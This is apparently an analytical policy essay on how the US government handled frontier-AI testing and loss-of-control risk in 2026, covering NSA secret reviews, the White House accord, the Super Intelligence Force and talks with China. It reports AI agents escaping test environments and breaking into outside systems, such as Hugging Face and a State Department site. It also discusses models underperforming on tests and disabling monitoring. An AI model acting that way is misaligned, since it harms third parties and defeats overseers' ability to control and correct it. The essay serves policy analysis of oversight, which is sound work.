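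Before the order, the NSA was already on a taskforce that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had set up to test models for national security risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The order changed its role from member of a civilian taskforce to judge. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part. This was a more ambitious aim than the White House had described in June, when it said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

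### What secrecy costs

**Outside scientists cannot check the tests.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA's test has 100 hacking tasks, ten of which are impossible because of mistakes, and that a model qualifies for review if it solves at least 60. A model that can solve 64 percent of the other 90 tasks will score about 58 and avoid the review. Outside researchers might notice the bad tasks, but the order lets only a few officials see them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the general point that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch errors. Similarly, General Groves's mistaken forecast of a twenty-year American monopoly on the bomb persisted partly because he kept its basis secret.

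The risk of error also depends on how good the testers are. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA has deep expertise in cybersecurity, so it may do well without help. But if it does badly, outsiders will probably not find out until a model it passed over causes trouble.

**Developers cannot know the threshold in advance**, although they can ask the NSA about a particular model. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict whether a model will face review before it finishes training it. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the government could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thought the order was a step in the right direction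 but worried that officials could "weaponize" it against companies they were fighting, like Anthropic. There is no evidence that the NSA has done this, but a secret threshold would make it hard for a company to prove unfair treatment or for the NSA to disprove it.

Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The order does not define passing, and a model can complete its 30 days whatever the testers find, so his remark does not show that Astra passed, though readers could easily assume it did. De Mooy expects companies to advertise that they have completed the review, which would reassure the public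 without revealing what the testers found.

Some people have to make decisions without these results. Protect Democracy's filing mentions California legislators voting on AI standards without seeing the federal framework, businesses making commitments under rules they can't see, and independent evaluators studying the same weaknesses. The California example is fair, even though plaintiffs exaggerate urgency, because a state can hardly avoid duplicating or contradicting a federal standard that its legislators cannot read.

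**Researchers without clearances, including most foreigners, lose access.** CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian agency. The analysts in the Journal's story thought this unlikely to continue under security agencies. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because open findings benefit later research (Budd (2026)). The order allows agencies to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but the agencies choose who sees them.

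Classification probably hinders testing for loss of control more than testing for hacking. The NSA employs some of the world's best hackers and may lose little by working alone on cyberattacks. But most people who study why models deceive their operators work at companies, universities and nonprofits, and many lack the American citizenship that a clearance normally requires. If the NSA's testers saw a model disable its monitoring, they might well be unable to ask the people who understand such behavior best.

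**Allies and rivals cannot verify American claims.** The evidence for this point is thinner. Budd praised CAISI for publicly exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid them. A foreign ministry can read such a report and rerun some of the tests, but it has little reason to believe a classified verdict on a Chinese model from a government that competes with China. The same applies to assurances about American models. If Washington told Beijing that American laboratories had their systems under control, Beijing would have to trust the claim or use spies to check it. Even Britain, which can run its own tests, needs American permission to get the newest models early.

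Some of these drawbacks predate EO 14409. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, and Biden had also ordered classified tests. But his civilian institute published some of its findings. The government stopped publishing in June 2026, and it is fair to blame that loss on the security approach, or at least on the officials who used it to gain control of testing.

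### What secrecy protects

One argument for secrecy is that people can prepare for a test they have seen. Developers want high scores on an ordinary benchmark, and a model that has practiced on the questions will look more capable than it is. But a high score on the NSA's test brings government review and perhaps a delay, so a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them while keeping its other hacking abilities. A published threshold might also tempt a developer to stop just below it. Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from training models to fail those specific tasks, but it doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested and underperforming on its own.

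Published test results can also help attackers. Companies with early access to Mythos reportedly used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. If a government report disclosed that a certain model could break into water plants' control systems, criminals would learn which model to steal and where to aim it, perhaps before any plant had fixed the flaw. They would learn that such a flaw exists even if the report left out technical details, and that is often the most valuable clue.

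Semafor's columnist adds that the government gets a head start on new methods of attack and defense, which it would want to hide from other countries anyway. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so if it tests models on techniques it uses itself, publishing the tests would expose its own operations.

Finally, the review is voluntary, and companies are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if its secrets stay safe. Trump's order promises to protect their confidential information and intellectual property. A developer that expected a public report on its model's faults might decline to take part. But the Congressional Research Service cautions that collecting sensitive details about every leading model makes the government a better target for thieves.

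These are good reasons, and De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that the government should review powerful models and classify some of the technical detail. But the reasons apply mainly to the test tasks and to unfixed flaws. A flaw is much less useful to attackers once it has been fixed, so the case for hiding it weakens with time. These reasons also don't justify withholding the number of models the NSA reviewed last year.

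The reasons for secrecy are also weaker for loss of control. A finding that a model lies to its operators is of little use to a criminal, but other developers could use it to check their own models. One complication is that models learn from public text and might learn how the tests for deception work. Testers could address this by publishing their conclusions and withholding the exact scenarios.

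### Public thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy's compromise comes from export controls. For decades the American government has published the technical limits above which a product needs scrutiny, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A company that makes encryption software can tell from the length of its key whether the rules apply, without knowing whether or how the NSA could break the encryption.

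Hacking ability is much harder to measure than the length of a key. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Biden's rules and several bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but it is a crude sign of danger. Better methods produce the same ability with less computation, and a little additional training can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models the government examines, and use secret tests to judge how dangerous they are.

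She would also limit the government's discretion once a review begins. The review would have to end within a fixed period with one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of a set length, or restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

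That last rule would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it is risky when the concern is loss of control. Testers who saw a model behave strangely on the 29th day would need more time, because such behavior is often hard to explain quickly. De Mooy's option of a limited delay would help if officials could invoke it on suspicion, without having to prove a danger.

The Federation of American Scientists published two narrower proposals on October 9. Under the first, the Pentagon would appoint some federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside reviewers of the NSA's standards. These centers already have technical staff and secure buildings for secret work, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

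Under the second proposal, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with early access in August, chosen by unpublished rules. Early access is worth a good deal of money, because a bank that gets a new model weeks early can repair its systems before its competitors do.

| Information | Best reason to hide it | Proposed treatment |
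|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers could train against them | Keep secret, but let government-funded research centers check the standards (Federation of American Scientists) |
| Threshold for review | Developers could stop just below it | Publish a rough screen and keep the detailed tests secret (De Mooy) |
| Specific flaws | Attackers could use them | Keep secret (De Mooy) |
| Number, length and outcome of reviews | Companies might be embarrassed | Publish yearly totals and announce any restriction promptly (De Mooy) |
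| Criteria for trusted partners | None that is convincing | Publish (Federation of American Scientists) |

The research centers would help with the first of the drawbacks described above, since someone outside the NSA could catch its mistakes. But they would be less independent of the government than of AI companies, because the Pentagon pays for much of their work. Their staff would also need clearances, so foreign researchers and most academics would still be excluded. Neither of the Federation's proposals would tell the public what a review had found. De Mooy's yearly totals would help a little, but a table showing that the NSA reviewed nine models and restricted one would not show whether that model was good at hacking or had refused to shut down.

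The White House could release the framework and let CAISI resume its reports without Congress. A later president could reverse that just as easily, so De Mooy also wants consequences when agencies fail to report, such as a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general. She points to two bills that would partly address this. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, whether a person or the AI system itself caused the incident.

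## The American response to the AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that models it was testing had entered other organizations' systems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked its agents to attack these targets.

Unlike the strategists of 2024 and 2025, advocates of the security framing could now point to a real case that officials could read about in a newspaper. It involved two of the best-known American developers and no foreign government.

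The attack on Hugging Face was a mild case of loss of control by the usual definitions. OpenAI says that the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and that it did not work out until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. The company could not correct the agents while it did not know they were misbehaving. But it moved to contain them once it knew, so on Stix and colleagues' scale the attack was a "deviation" or, at most, a "bounded" loss of control. An official could reasonably see it as a warning of something worse, or as evidence that companies can deal with incidents their own agents cause.

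### Calls to slow down

Some AI company employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes the essay's main demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate internationally.

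Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so its chief executive may sincerely want a slowdown but be unable to start one. Agreeing on a pace with competitors carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs soon filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination. Both problems give a company reasons to want the government to set the pace. A skeptic could add that the leading companies have the least to lose if everyone slows down.

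On September 23 Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, according to the Associated Press. The Council is about the closest thing the world has to a security body for threats to all of humanity, but each of its permanent members, including the United States and China, has a veto.

### What the administration answered

The Pentagon responded as critics of the security framing had predicted. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, told Politico that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks. According to Népszava's report on the interview, he also called it a race the United States must not lose.

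Cameron Stanley, who oversees digital technology and AI at the Pentagon, acknowledged on the day of the Security Council briefing that any new technology carries risks, but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He was speaking hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in the United States. He also said that up to two million people a week were using the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, compared with about 80,000 who had used AI before it.

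Stanley's argument works as an objection to a pause that only Americans observe. If Chinese companies carried on, they might catch up, and the world might be no safer. The argument is weaker against what people were proposing. Amodei had asked for cooperation between countries. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill that same day to pause advanced AI development, wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause together. "Disarmament" is also an odd word for a slowdown, because the Pentagon would keep every model it already had.

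President Trump refused to slow down, saying that people would keep control of advanced AI and that China would benefit from American restrictions. MeriTalk reports that he also described opposition to AI and data centers as a "SICK conspiracy". If he is right that people will keep control, there is no need to slow down, and the argument about China is unnecessary. But the China argument is harder for advocates to answer, because it can persuade even an official who was alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face.

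Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat whose bill with Josh Hawley had covered AI systems that defy their operators, made the opposite security argument most clearly. He said that a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organization. Advocates had hoped the Pentagon itself would make this argument, but Blumenthal made it as a complaint against the department, which he said was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided responsibility for this one.

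Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, asked Congress to pass an AI law without delay. Népszava describes a proposal that would create a new review process and require human judgment over the decisions of autonomous systems.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, Amodei and Zuckerberg. They promised four layers of control:

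1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the team and the auditor.

The first promise responds directly to the summer's incidents. It covers what a model does, whether or not a criminal or foreign spy is directing it, and it applies during training, before the government's voluntary review under EO 14409 begins.

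Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". So the content of the companies' promises reflected the danger from the systems, but the promises were voluntary partly because of the fear of falling behind. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had gone in the opposite direction from June, when it had at least arranged for the government to examine models itself.

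The administration had a case for this approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A voluntary promise can take effect at once, and the companies know better than any agency how their models behave. Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a general slowdown, stressed the importance of public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord let him reassure the public without agreeing to slow down.

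The auditor is probably the weakest layer. Listed companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law requires the audit, and a regulator can punish an auditor who does it badly. An AI company that dislikes its auditor's findings could hire another one. California had just passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, which might help. Some industry leaders had asked Washington for binding rules in the weeks before the signing, but Trump ruled them out.

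### An intelligence chief in charge

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said its purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) adds that the task force would also protect Americans' interests and report to Trump and his chief of staff.

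Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, the Hindustan Times reports, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, takes part from outside. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the group had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

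*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force met and adopted its charter on October 15. The group has 120 days from that date, until mid-February 2027, to tell Trump what role the government should play. Under the charter, its advice should cover standards for advanced models, cybersecurity and civil liberties, as well as the possible downsides of excessive regulation. One proposal in the charter is to examine whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards.

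At its first meeting, the group commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third is the nearest the administration came to putting loss of control on an official agenda. David Sacks, who chairs the science advisers, had worried in June that overzealous testing would slow the industry. He was an unlikely choice to lead a study of whether companies can control their models, though *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the study will draw on outside experts, including Nobel laureates.

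Michael was assigned to design a system for companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", in the White House's words, quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. A good system could matter a lot, since the government can't respond to an escape it doesn't know about. But Michael works for the Pentagon, which was still fighting Anthropic in court over the company's blacklisting. A company in that position might hesitate to tell the department that its model had misbehaved. A reporting duty also covers only what a company has noticed, and in July OpenAI took about a week to notice an incident.

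#### Whether this counts as success

Advocates had wanted national security officials to take charge of the problem, and the country's most senior intelligence official now had. He had access to secrets and the president's attention, and under NSPM-11 his office was already helping to write the methods for testing AI in security agencies. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or failure to take responsibility. Scientists who worry about AI had been asking for that tone for years, but they had mostly asked people with less power.

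Clayton, however, has emphasized the danger of losing the AI race. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). On October 13 prosecutors announced the arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Clayton said the case showed why winning the race is "a national security prerogative", according to *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). He listed China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries to stay ahead of.

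His conclusion does not follow from the case. If outsiders can record a laboratory's meetings, the remedy is to search the rooms and vet the staff. A laboratory that works faster without these precautions gives a spy more to steal. The bugging case involved a human suspect and foreign rivals, so it was closer to an intelligence chief's usual work than incidents involving AI agents acting without human direction.

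Yet Clayton has an unusual background for an intelligence chief. He had been director of national intelligence for only two months when Trump gave him the AI job, and he had earlier chaired the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). His models for AI oversight are the risk rules that the SEC and the Federal Reserve developed with banks. Advocates who wanted a security ally may have gained a financial regulator with an intelligence agency's access, and that combination could suit the problem better than a regulator or an intelligence chief alone.

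Clayton had gained little authority. Bloomberg, citing a White House account, reported that the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Nothing the White House had released by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, which they could already do before the task force existed. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, a commentary in Mint, was more favorable, calling Clayton's remit a fine starting place for a government that had until recently paid little attention.

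The appointment was therefore a success for anyone who wanted a hearing. Whether it helps with loss of control depends on the study of model control and on whether reporting becomes mandatory, neither of which was settled by early December.

### Crime, cyber threat, faulty product or loss of control

American officials described the incidents, and the danger behind them, in several ways. Each description gives the job to someone different.

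| Description | Who used it | Who has to act | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | The Justice Department | Prosecutors | A system that nobody directed |
| Cyber threat | Clayton, on infrastructure | Owners of networks | A system that already has legitimate access |
| Faulty product | Clayton, on company responsibility | The developer | Harm too large for a company to repair |
| Loss of control | Blumenthal, and Jay Obernolte in the House | Whoever can limit how companies build and use models | A reliable way to measure the danger in advance |

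The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of October 13. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is meant to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. These are all people or organizations with an illegal purpose. A prosecutor might put a careless AI company in the last category, but the main American hacking law covers people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face.

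In his CNBC interview, Clayton mostly treated the danger as a cyber threat. He said that AI amplifies existing risks to water, electricity and defense networks, and that the government was concentrating on hardening them. Hardening helps against any intruder, and network owners can fix flaws without taking a position on superintelligence. However, it does not change anything at the laboratory where the agents came from.

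The next day, Clayton discussed a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a recurrence, and cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He rejected the idea that a company could blame an agent's independence. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites.

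This liability rule is sensible for accidents on this scale. It gives developers a reason to spend money on control, and it keeps attention on American companies rather than a foreign enemy, which critics of the security framing had doubted an intelligence official would do. But liability makes someone pay after the harm, so it does little about an accident that would bankrupt the company or kill the people it should compensate. The worst loss-of-control scenarios are of that kind, and a government would have to act before the harm occurred.

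Clayton's remit includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", where "SI" stands for super intelligence. Like "malicious" in Biden's memorandum, "enabled" suggests that somebody is using the system, but Blumenthal's phrase, a runaway AI, does not. The wording affects who prepares for what, because a plan for AI-enabled attacks might not cover how to shut down an American model that its own developer can't stop.

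### After the midterm elections

Voters showed in the November midterm elections that they viewed AI unfavorably, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). This doesn't show why, though the earlier message tests suggest the reason was AI's effect on jobs rather than the risk of extinction. The Super Intelligence Force left the effects on workers to the Department of Labor.

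Trump's most visible response was to push a new name for the technology. On the day of the accord, he ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. After the election, he announced that the SEC would make the term mandatory. Requiring companies to use it might take a long rulemaking process and could violate their freedom of speech. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53 percent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence".

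The renaming complicates the debate about control. Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner and the signatories of the 2025 call for a ban used "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people. The US government now uses the term even for a chatbot that answers questions about passports. Sanders wants an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, and people who read government documents carelessly might think he wants to prohibit everything the government calls by that name. In his order, Trump asked for a draft legal definition within 60 days, which could clear up the confusion or make it part of the law.

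The Justice Department announced its task force on November 5, two days after the election. The memorandum behind it was already three weeks old, so the task force was not a reaction to the result. When Sean Cairncross left that month, the working group on the accord lost one of its two leaders.

On December 3, officials and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. Each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to CNA. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The election may have made both sides more eager to show progress, though a pledge signed in September would have needed deadlines anyway. The White House also repeated its view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no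 immediate and widespread threat.

iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on the December meeting, says that Trump still did not share the fear of AI escaping control and insisted that nobody could hold back its development.

The election's larger effect will probably come through Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Clayton's recommendations will reach Trump about six weeks later. Congress already has a bill to work from, the FRONTIER Act, which would require many of the measures the accord only requests, such as risk management inside companies and independent evaluation. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need Republican votes to override him, and they might get some from those who already treat loss of control as a serious danger, such as Hawley.

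### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in late September that AI needed safety measures, according to a headline in iDNES.cz. Axios reported that on September 25 the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Americans said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

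The incident channel could be useful if, for example, AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese electricity company during a test. China's security services would probably suspect American spies, and they might retaliate before the laboratory noticed that the agents had escaped. A quick call could prevent that if Beijing believed the explanation.

But two governments can want such a channel while each still regards the other as the main danger. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. In this case, the two sides share a fear of misunderstanding each other, which is different from a shared fear of AI.

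The two governments would give stronger evidence that they see a common threat if they agreed to limit what their companies may build, or promised to warn each other when a domestic model escapes. The public announcements included no such limit. An incident channel could carry warnings, but only if a government were willing to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival that might exploit it. Trump had given no sign of wanting limits. He signed an unenforceable accord four days after the announcement, and three weeks after the announcement Clayton said on television that America had to stay ahead of its adversaries, including the Chinese.

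The dialogue therefore falls well short of macrosecuritization, but it is still a greater acknowledgment of the danger than Trump made at home. If he were certain that people would always control AI, he would have little need to discuss its accidents with Xi. Talks with China could also weaken his best argument against restrictions, that they would bind only Americans.
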